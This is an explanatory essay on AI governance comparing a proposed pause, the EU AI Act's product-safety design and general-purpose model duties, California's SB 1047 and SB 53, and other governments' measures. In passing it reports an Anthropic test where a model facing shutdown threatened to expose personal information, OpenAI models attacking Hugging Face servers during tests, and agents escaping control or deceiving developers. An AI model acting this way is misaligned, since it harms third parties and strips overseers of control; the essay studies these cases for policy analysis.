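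A list this long attracts allies, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former adviser, have joined in opposing data centres. The long list also makes the moratorium very hard to end, because progress on AI safety alone would not be enough. Since the bill leaves existing data centres running, it would slow the growth of computing power without preventing any company from training a dangerous model with the computers it already has.

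### The price of waiting

Amodei, who trained as a biologist, expects AI to bring great benefits in medicine, and a long stop would delay them. Suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year. A ten-year delay would cost ten million lives. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than

**10 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.125%.**

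That threshold looks low, but nobody can measure a change in risk that small. The people who would die waiting for a treatment are also easier to identify than the people a ban would save. A narrow ban would sacrifice fewer of AI's benefits, because companies could keep selling and improving systems that are well below the limit. The MIRI treaty would allow existing uses but prevent most further improvement.

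The companies' own pauses were too short to show much about these larger costs. OpenAI reported "great cost" from its security changes, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who said the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million. Anthropic's shares rose nearly 16% on the day it announced its delay. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, but they evidently did not think a six-week delay would ruin the company.

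Losing ground to rivals is a more serious drawback. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and the six-month pause in the 2023 letter would use up at least half. He also thinks it matters a great deal who builds AI first, because he does not want an authoritarian state to do so. Someone who expects that nobody will be able to control superintelligence will care less about who builds it, but should still worry if the country that takes the lead is less careful.

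Supporters of a ban answer that countries should stop together. The U.S. Senate bill quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined in, and Amodei as saying he favours trying to slow down on similar terms. The bill would also stop U.S. exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. That could slow countries that depend on American chips, but China is already building its own. Until countries have an agreement that each side can check, a country has reason to promise restraint and keep training AI models.

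A pause can also leave behind a stock of unused hardware. Suppose governments stop large training runs for two years while companies go on installing chips, so that the compute available for a single run still grows fourfold a year. If training also becomes three times as efficient each year, the first run after the pause could use

**4² × 3² = 144**

times as much effective compute as the last one before it. Without the pause, developers would have covered that distance in several smaller steps and had a chance to find problems at each one. With it, society gains two years to prepare and then faces the whole increase at once.

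The real jump would probably be smaller, because companies would buy fewer chips if they could not train on them. They would still want chips to run existing models, though, and many of those chips can also train new ones. Governments could limit the jump by restricting new data centres during the pause, or by raising the limit on the size of training runs in stages after the pause ends. If each stage raised the limit fourfold, for example, a 144-fold increase would take four stages, and officials could require new safety tests before each.

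## Is the EU AI Act a product-safety law?

Most of the European Union's AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024, is product-safety law. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and modelled it on the rules for goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Lawmakers later added a chapter on general-purpose models. It requires developers to consider whether people could lose control of an AI model, a danger that ordinary products such as toys don't pose.

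### The CE mark

EU product laws set broad safety goals and leave the details to standards bodies, whose committees draw heavily on industry. If a manufacturer follows an officially recognised ("harmonised") standard, its product is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment to show that the product meets the requirements, then attaches the CE mark found on toys and phone chargers. National authorities check goods on sale and can order recalls.

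*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the AI Act as a module of this system. Under Article 74(1) of the Act, authorities must read any mention of a "product" in the EU's market-surveillance regulation as including AI systems. Claire Boine and David Rolnick wrote in a critical 2025 article that the Act is "rooted in classic EU product safety law" (quoted in Pistillo, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, 2025).

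Article 3 defines two especially important terms. "Placing on the market" means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time, and many of the Act's duties depend on it. "Intended purpose" means the use that the provider (the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name) describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

An AI system's intended purpose largely determines how strict the Act's rules for it are. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists four tiers: banned practices such as social scoring, high-risk systems, systems that must disclose that they are AI, and everything else, which is most AI.

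### A hiring tool, step by step

Take a company that sells software for ranking job applicants. Annex III, point 4, lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do only minor tasks, but not systems that profile people, and ranking applicants by their personal history is profiling. The company therefore has to go through these steps:

1. Identify what could go wrong, such as unfairly rejecting older applicants, and reduce those risks (Article 9).
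2. Check the training data for errors and bias (Article 10).
3. Write technical documentation and make the software keep logs (Articles 11 and 12, Annex IV).
4. Give employers clear instructions and a practical way to oversee and overrule the software (Articles 13 and 14).
5. Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and state the accuracy in the instructions (Article 15).
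6. Run a quality management system (Article 17).
7. Carry out the conformity assessment (Article 43, Annex VI).
8. Sign a declaration, attach the CE mark and register the system in an EU database (Articles 47 to 49).
9. Monitor the software after sale, report serious incidents, and repair or withdraw it if it breaks the rules (Articles 20, 72 and 73).

The employer is the deployer. Under Article 26 it has to follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and tell applicants that it is using the software.

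The company that makes recruitment software does the conformity assessment itself. No official or outside laboratory has to examine the software before employers can buy it, whereas the FDA examined the retina scanner IDx-DR before doctors could use it. The CE mark on a hiring tool is therefore the company's own claim that the tool meets the Act's requirements, and authorities may check that claim later.

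Standards also work less well for fairness than for electrical safety. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the software recommends 200 of the men and 150 of the women. Women are three quarters as likely as men to be recommended. A standard can specify how to calculate that ratio, but whether 75% is acceptable depends on the job, the applicants and discrimination law. Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit examined this mismatch in a 2025 article that places the Act "Between the Rock of Product Safety and the Hard Place of Fundamental Rights".

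The standards are also late. For that reason, and because national authorities were not ready, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply to hiring tools and other Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys, from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery largely under the machinery regulation, which makes that part of the Act even more like ordinary product law.

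According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027, before the rules take effect, could therefore keep selling the same version to private employers without a conformity assessment. Worse, if it later redesigned the tool to remove a bias, it might have to comply with all the high-risk rules for the first time.

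### The chapter on general-purpose models

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) credits the Act with making "general-purpose AI" a regulatory category. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently do many different tasks, regardless of how the provider markets it. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it.

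Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose AI models. They must document the model and its testing for regulators (Annex XI) and explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it (Annex XII). They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Most open-weight developers are exempt from the two documentation duties.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models, with effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that can spread widely. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have the necessary "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception.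 The Commission can also use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate a model trained with less compute as having systemic risk. It can change the threshold without new legislation, which helps because fixed thresholds become outdated, and it was reviewing the number in 2026.

Article 55 requires providers of these models to:

- evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from their development, sale or use;
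- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

An open licence does not exempt the model's maker from these duties. Unlike the hiring tool, the model gets no CE mark, and its maker's duties depend on what the model can do, regardless of its stated purpose.

### What the Code of Practice requires

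Article 55 is short, so independent experts spelled out its duties in a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that signatories to the Code must always assess four risks from their most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Act's articles do not name this danger, though recital 110 mentions problems of control. A company that signs the Code has to test for loss of control even if it considers the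 risk unrealistic.

Testers have to test the model with tools and on long tasks, because a model that answers single questions harmlessly may behave differently as an AI agent. They also have to consider whether the model might collude with other AI systems. The company then compares the results with risk tiers it defined in advance, leaving a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. Outside evaluators also have a role.

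If the risk is unacceptable, the company must not go ahead, and Pistillo points out that this applies to developing and using a model as well as selling it. The Code therefore already imposes a conditional pause much like the one Amodei wants. But the company chooses the risk tiers and is the first to judge whether the model has reached them. A rushed company could set them leniently, and the AI Office would need considerable expertise to prove it wrong.

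The Code extends the Act's rules on incident reporting. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. If an AI agent breaks out of its test environment but is caught before doing damage, the escape may not qualify. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories must report within five days.

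Under Recital 41 of the Omnibus, codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". This contradicts Gardhouse and colleagues, who write that following the Code gives a company that presumption, as a harmonised standard would. A signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but it has less legal protection than a toy maker that follows a toy standard.

### Models without a single purpose

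A law based on intended purpose needs a way to decide when a general-purpose model counts as a hiring tool. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, as Gardhouse and colleagues summarise them, treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the rest of the material suggests customers could use the system for hiring. The rule is sensible, but it may encourage providers to formally ban uses that they expect customers to try anyway.

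A specialised model can present the reverse problem. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines a biology model that might make biological weapons easier to develop. The paper finds that the systemic-risk rules don't seem to cover ESM3, because the Act is ambiguous and the Commission reads "general-purpose" narrowly. The Commission can designate models below 10^25 operations, but only if they are general-purpose. Annex III does not list biological design either, so neither part of the Act seems to cover the danger.

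Companies that modify someone else's model present a third difficulty. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they do not automatically take on all of a provider's duties. The Commission's guidelines draw the line at a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, that is

**6 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 2 × 10^25.**

Removing the model's safeguards would take a tiny fraction of that amount. The rule spares thousands of small firms from paperwork, but it depends on how much a company has spent on changing the model, not on how dangerous the change is.

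### Models that never go on sale

Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers models that a developer uses only internally. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service, which under Article 3(11) includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". If OpenAI gave an internal assistant to staff in an EU office, the Act could well apply.

For models as such, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market. Pistillo argues that this can include internal use. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. Under other EU rules, "commercial activity" is broad enough to include use in a company's own business, and the Commission's guidelines give internal use as an example of placing a model on the market. The argument is plausible, but it relies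 on a very broad reading of "market", which the EU's Court of Justice could reject. It is also hard to see how the argument would cover a model that a company uses only in San Francisco to design its next model.

The European Commission is stricter about the largest models. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that recital 97's exemption for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. But a recital helps to interpret a law and cannot override its articles. Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service.

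The models in the Hugging Face break-in were in training and testing, and OpenAI did not intend to release them, so it could rely on both exclusions. Article 2(8) does not exclude "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase fits a planned trial better than an escape. If OpenAI had been preparing the same models for sale in Europe, Article 55 would have been much easier to apply, because it covers risks from development. The Act may therefore impose fewer duties on a developer that keeps a dangerous model to itself than on one that plans to sell it.

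That is a strange result for anyone who fears a successor, especially because the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Pistillo concludes that the Act can apply to internal use unless a company develops and uses a system only for scientific research. A company might well describe automating its own research as scientific research.

### Agents between provider and deployer

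Suppose an employer gives a general-purpose AI agent access to its email and asks it to fill a vacancy. The agent reads 300 applications and invites five people to interview, which is what the hiring tool does. Under Article 25, an employer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The employer would have to carry out a conformity assessment, prepare the technical documentation and meet the provider's other obligations, though it knows little about how the agent works.

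According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Omnibus amends Article 25(2) to make the original provider help by sharing technical documents and known limitations and giving access for testing. But these duties don't apply if the provider "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer whose materials all rule out use in hiring could therefore avoid both the high-risk rules and the duty to help, leaving the employer responsible for a system it can't inspect.

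Suppose instead that the employer only asked the agent to deal with a staff shortage, and the agent decided to advertise a job and screen the applicants. It would be hard to say that anyone had changed the agent's intended purpose. The Act also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but Article 3(13) defines this in terms of human behaviour or interaction with other systems. At least on a natural reading, that does not include an agent's own choice of method.

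*Mind The Gap* (2026) goes further and argues that the line between provider and deployer "collapses" when a company takes an open-weight model, makes it run in a loop and connects it to a live database. That seems too strong, because the company has built a new AI system and, if it uses the system under its own name, is its provider. The harder problem, which Gardhouse and colleagues identify, is that knowledge and responsibility end up with different parties. The developer, who understands the model, can't foresee every set of tools that customers will give it, and the customers who choose those tools don't understand the model.

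They also doubt that the Act's tests suit AI agents. In one of their examples, an agent allocates scarce housing assistance, and no single answer is correct, so its "accuracy" has little meaning. In another, Anthropic gave a model a broad goal and access to a simulated company's emails. When the model learned that managers planned to shut it down, it threatened to reveal personal information about someone. Article 3(18) defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so an agent that achieves that purpose through blackmail could score well. The duty to manage risks under Article 9 should cover such behaviour, but it applies only to high-risk systems.

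Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the Act's approach is arguably appropriate for conventional AI and even for systems that generate text and images. Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, which lost money selling metal cubes below cost. This use was not high-risk, and requiring a conformity assessment for it would achieve little. Gardhouse and colleagues' criticism is strongest where an agent moves between uses that the Act treats differently.

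### Enforcement by December 2026

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to enforce those duties; disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material |
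| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices |

Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can demand information from model providers, evaluate their models and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, but the ceiling is the same for a missing training-data summary as for failing to prevent a catastrophe. Fines do not compensate the people harmed, and the Product Liability Directive would not help a job applicant whose only loss was the job.

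According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began. The AI Office also supervises AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, so it can examine OpenAI's own AI agents together with the models behind them. When an unrelated company builds an agent on OpenAI's model, national authorities usually supervise the agent while the AI Office supervises the model.

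The Commission sent its first formal information requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and says that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training-data summaries or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

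In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the EU had sufficient tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. Arab48 reports that she pointed to rules covering a model's whole life cycle and a scientific panel of 60 experts. She is right about models that companies sell in Europe, where the Commission has more formal power over them than it has yet used. Her claim is weaker for research models that stay inside an American laboratory.

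No provider of a general-purpose model appears to have been fined or found non-compliant by early December. The most visible action concerned a familiar kind of harmful product, "nudification" apps. When the ban on AI-generated intimate images took effect on 2 December, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about these apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It sent the requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

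## Why did California reject SB 1047 and adopt SB 53?

The EU largely cannot regulate a research model that stays inside an American laboratory, but California often can. Governor Gavin Newsom wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. California's legislature has passed two bills on the most capable models, both by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later.

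Legislators supported both bills. The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The Senate's final vote on SB 53 was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom alone rejected SB 1047, so the explanation must lie in his reasons, in pressure on him, or in the differences between the two texts.

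### The two texts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) set the same compute threshold but differ in other ways.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training compute | Over 10^26 operations, including later training |
| Companies | Developers of these models; operators of large computing clusters | Developers of these models, with most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
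| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or, for most categories, $500 million in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Before training | Security measures, shutdown capability, written safety protocol | No separate duty |
| Before release | Tests and safeguards; no release if the risk is unreasonable | A published report on the model |
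| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Largest fine for a developer | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

Before training began, SB 1047 would have required a developer to have a way to stop the training run and every copy of the model it controlled, though not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care that the model did not cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a biological attack or a cyberattack on the power grid. To decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared its precautions with those of its competitors. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally,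 except to train and evaluate it.

The fines in the table would have applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model with $100 million of training compute, they could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The attorney general could also have sued for damages, and developers could not have used contracts to pass their liability on to customers. Cloud companies would have had to identify anyone renting enough computing power to train such a model, and be able to shut that computing power off.

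SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets danger thresholds, tests against them, secures its model weights and manages risks from models it uses internally. But the law doesn't say how strict any of this should be, so a company can comply with a lenient framework. The state can fine a company for breaking its own rules or making misleading statements about them. This resembles an express warranty in product law, which holds a seller to the promises it chose to make. For the smallest company that counts as large, the maximum fine amounts to 0.2% of yearly revenue.

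SB 53 also protects employees who work on safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

### One incident under both bills

SB 53 is milder than SB 1047, but it describes the danger of losing control of AI more directly. SB 1047 counted damage by a poorly supervised AI system mainly when the same act by a human would have been a crime. SB 53 has a similar clause and adds a separate one for a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". In the bill's findings, the Legislature lists loss of control next to hacking and biological attacks.

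SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrower, however. SB 1047 treated a model's unrequested behaviour as an incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, and the unplanned attack on Hugging Face's servers by OpenAI's models arguably did. OpenAI connected the attack to its tests on 20 July 2026. If the models were large enough for both bills to cover, SB 1047 would have given OpenAI until 23 July at the latest to tell the attorney general.

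Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures somebody. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. The investigators found little sign that the AI agents meant to deceive humans, so OpenAI may not have had to file an incident report with California.

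Neither bill would clearly have prevented the attack. SB 1047's ban on risky use exempted training and reasonable evaluation, which is what OpenAI was doing. The bill's rules on security and reasonable care would still have applied.

### The veto message

Newsom accepted that AI could cause a catastrophe, writing that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He objected to how the bill chose what to regulate, for two reasons that are hard to reconcile.

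One reason was that size is a poor guide to danger. Small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law about large ones could give the public "a false sense of security". This objection concerns what a model can do, whatever it is sold for, so it has little to do with the product view, and if taken seriously it is a reason to regulate more models. It also identifies a real weakness in SB 1047. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold every year, but the $100 million cost floor would have moved only with inflation. As training got cheaper, equally capable models would have fallen below that floor, and the agency could not have brought them back under the law.

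Newsom's other objection was that the bill ignored whether a system was used in "high-risk environments", for critical decisions or with sensitive data. This argument treats AI as a product, and the EU's rules for hiring tools follow the same logic. It fits the harms covered by SB 1047 much less well, because someone can ask for help with a pathogen from a laptop at home, using the same model that other people use to summarise meetings.

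He added that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Strictly speaking, the bill regulated developers, not functions, so a shop that used a covered model to sort film reviews would have had no duties under it. The complaint is fairer if he meant the cost, since the developer would have paid for audits and safeguards even if every customer used the model only for basic tasks.

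A rule based on the setting in which a model is used would also miss the small, dangerous model that worried Newsom. To satisfy both objections, a law would need reliable tests of what each model can do. Newsom's request for rules based on "empirical evidence and science" suggests he would favor such tests, but he didn't say what California should do until they exist.

SB 53 resolves neither objection. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, adds a test of company size, and, on how a model is used, requires developers only to list its intended uses. The California Legislature concedes in its findings that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and need another law. Newsom could reply that a crude threshold matters less for deciding who must publish documents than for deciding who may release a model. That defence is reasonable, but it implies that how demanding the duties were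 mattered more to him than the veto message suggests.

### For and against SB 1047

SB 1047 would have let the state block a release and judge whether a company's policy was good enough. Wiener nonetheless presented it as a "commonsense measure" that wrote into law what large AI companies had already promised, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The blogger Zvi likewise argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly told companies to have a policy, disclose it and follow it, which is a better description of SB 53.

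Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in "oversight of massive corporations" (quoted in GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*), a criticism that a supporter of ordinary product regulation could also have made.

OpenAI argued that SB 1047 would "stifle innovation" and drive talent out of California, according to Linklaters' *A delicate balance*. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* notes that the Chamber of Commerce also urged a veto. Some opponents had no obvious commercial stake, including the academics and political leaders Linklaters lists.

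Someone could also oppose SB 1047 on Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that the state should not act on controversial beliefs that people can reasonably reject. The bill assumed that training compute indicates how dangerous a model is, that a developer can judge before release whether a risk is unreasonable, and that the developer is well placed to prevent misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the persuasive email counts against the last assumption.

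The principle is a stronger objection to some parts of the bill than to others. A developer that looked carefully and found no unreasonable risk could have released its model, so the ban would have had little effect if the danger was imaginary. The audits, shutdown systems and customer checks would have cost money whether or not the danger was real. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", so legislators could not point to harm that such models had done.

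### The working group

Around the time of the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to propose something better. One was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had been a vocal opponent of SB 1047 and ran an AI start-up that had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024). The other two were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. The group's reviewers were more varied, and included both Narayanan and Yoshua Bengio, who later called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

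Bommasani, Singer and colleagues presented the group's conclusions in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, without taking a position on any bill. They accepted that powerful AI could do severe and possibly irreversible harm, but did not try to settle the disagreement among experts about how likely this is. They wanted policy to draw on evidence from simulations, modelling and the history of other technologies, as well as from harm that has already happened. This gave Newsom some of the evidence he had asked for without waiting for a disaster.

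The report's approach, "trust but verify", starts from the fact that AI companies know the most about their own models. It compares them with tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and cancer. The report recommends publishing safety practices, protecting whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and reporting harmful incidents to the government. People can support these measures whether they think catastrophe is unlikely and want to find out, or think it is likely and want a warning, though a warning is useful only if someone has the power to act on it. That shared support made the report a workable basis for moving from SB 1047 to SB 53.

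SB 53 adopted much of this but departed from the report in two places. Bommasani and colleagues list third-party evaluation among the key instruments, but SB 53 requires a company only to describe how it uses outside assessors, if it does. SB 53 also includes a generic threshold based on company size, which they had advised against because a small firm can build an influential model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had done.

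### What the industry won

The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) hints at a simpler explanation in its headline: the companies didn't want SB 1047. The best evidence for their influence comes from the second bill. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reports that legislators then narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Among other changes, they:

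- removed the audits;
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million;
- limited some reportable incidents to those that actually cause harm;
- took contractors out of the whistleblower protections;
- made companies' assessments of internal use confidential.

So an outside tester who finds something alarming has less protection than an employee, and the public may never hear of a danger in a model the company doesn't release. These changes favour the industry. The working group's report supported outside assessment, so it can't explain why the audits were dropped.

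The state Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still opposed the amended bill unless legislators changed it further. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and wanted 60 days to correct mistakes. They also cited DeepSeek to argue that the law should be based on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, an argument close to the one Newsom had made a year earlier. Other groups, such as the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright, but Newsom signed it.

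The industry was also divided. Anthropic backed SB 53 and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The company said SB 53 would mostly formalise what it and its main rivals already did, and would stop competition from pushing them to disclose less. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so it had little to lose from a law requiring one, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

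Industry pressure therefore explains much of why SB 53 became so weak, but it is harder to show that pressure decided the veto. Newsom's veto message opens with the importance of California's AI companies, and he chose an opponent of the bill to help design its replacement. He may have given in to pressure, but both facts are also consistent with a sincere belief that the bill would damage the state's economy. The committee's list of cuts includes neither a ban on dangerous releases nor a duty to build a shutdown system. Wiener had apparently dropped those provisions already, and the veto gave him good reason to do so.

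### Did the product view win?

SB 53 has neither rules for particular uses nor a way to make companies pay for harm, and it presumably would have had both if the product view had won. It covers models according to the amount of computing used to train them, and only the attorney general can collect its fines. SB 1047, the vetoed bill, did more with liability, through reasonable care, damages and limits on contracts. Even its ban on unreasonably risky releases resembles the rule that a company may not sell a dangerously defective product. SB 53 did leave out the provisions of SB 1047 closest to the agent view, which were the shutdown capability and the controls on computing clusters.

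The larger change was from preventing harm to disclosing risk. SB 1047 would have let the state go to court to stop a company that had accurately described a danger and decided to accept it. Under SB 53, such a company breaks the law only if it also violates its own framework. That is acceptable to people who expect mistakes to be recoverable, because publicity, lawsuits and later legislation can correct the company, but it gives people who fear an irreversible failure better information without a way to prevent one.

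The information companies disclose under SB 53 is only as reliable as the checks on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The confidential summaries give officials more information, but the companies write those too.

### Other states

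New York's legislature passed the similar RAISE Act in 2025. That version required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, gave contractors whistleblower protection, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York finalised the act in 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq. Illinois has taken up the subject in SB 315.

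California has returned to the question of who checks the companies' claims with two bills from September 2026. AB 1405 concerns AI auditors, and SB 813 concerns independent organisations that verify AI systems. Federal law could pre-empt all these state rules, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

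## Which view have governments acted on since 2023?

The findings in SB 53 warn of AI that evades human control, yet the law mostly requires companies to publish documents. Official language can be even more misleading. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* explains that the order temporarily uses the definition of AI already in federal law. That definition covers machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", so it includes spam filters. The US government therefore uses "super intelligence" to mean software that works towards goals people have set, which is nearly the opposite of what Miotti or Yudkowsky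 mean by the word.

### Words and triggers

A fairer test records four things about each measure: how officials described AI, what the measure regulates (a use, a system, a developer or an input), what triggers it, and whether it is binding.

What triggers a rule is usually the best evidence of which view a government has acted on. A government acting on the product view would attach duties to the sale or use of a system. On the agent view, duties would start earlier, when a model reaches a certain ability or amount of training compute, even if nobody plans to sell it. A government that sees AI mainly as a source of national power would care who gets it, so its rules would depend on a customer's nationality or a chip's destination.

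| Measure | What officials said AI was | What it regulates | Trigger | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, since 2022 | A technology with military uses | An input | A chip's performance and destination | Yes |
| UK white paper, March 2023 | A technology for existing regulators to handle | Uses | Each regulator's own law | No new duties |
| China's generative AI rules, August 2023 | A service that must produce acceptable content | Systems and uses | Offering the service to the public | Yes |
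| US executive order, October 2023 | A source of both promise and danger | Developers | 10^26 operations, less for biology models | Yes, until January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | A possible cause of catastrophe | Nothing | None | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | A product, and for some models a systemic risk | Uses and developers | Intended purpose; 10^25 operations | Yes |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | A race to win | Mainly the government itself | None | No |
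| California's SB 53, September 2025 | A possible source of catastrophic risk | Developers | 10^26 operations; revenue for most duties | Yes |
| US executive order, June 2026 | A national strength that brings security risks | Developers | Score on a secret test of hacking ability | No |
| Fable 5 order, June 2026 | A security risk in foreign hands | Two models | A letter from the Commerce Secretary | Yes, for 18 days |
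| China's rules on human-like services, July 2026 | A companion that can harm its users | A use | Imitating a human personality | Yes |
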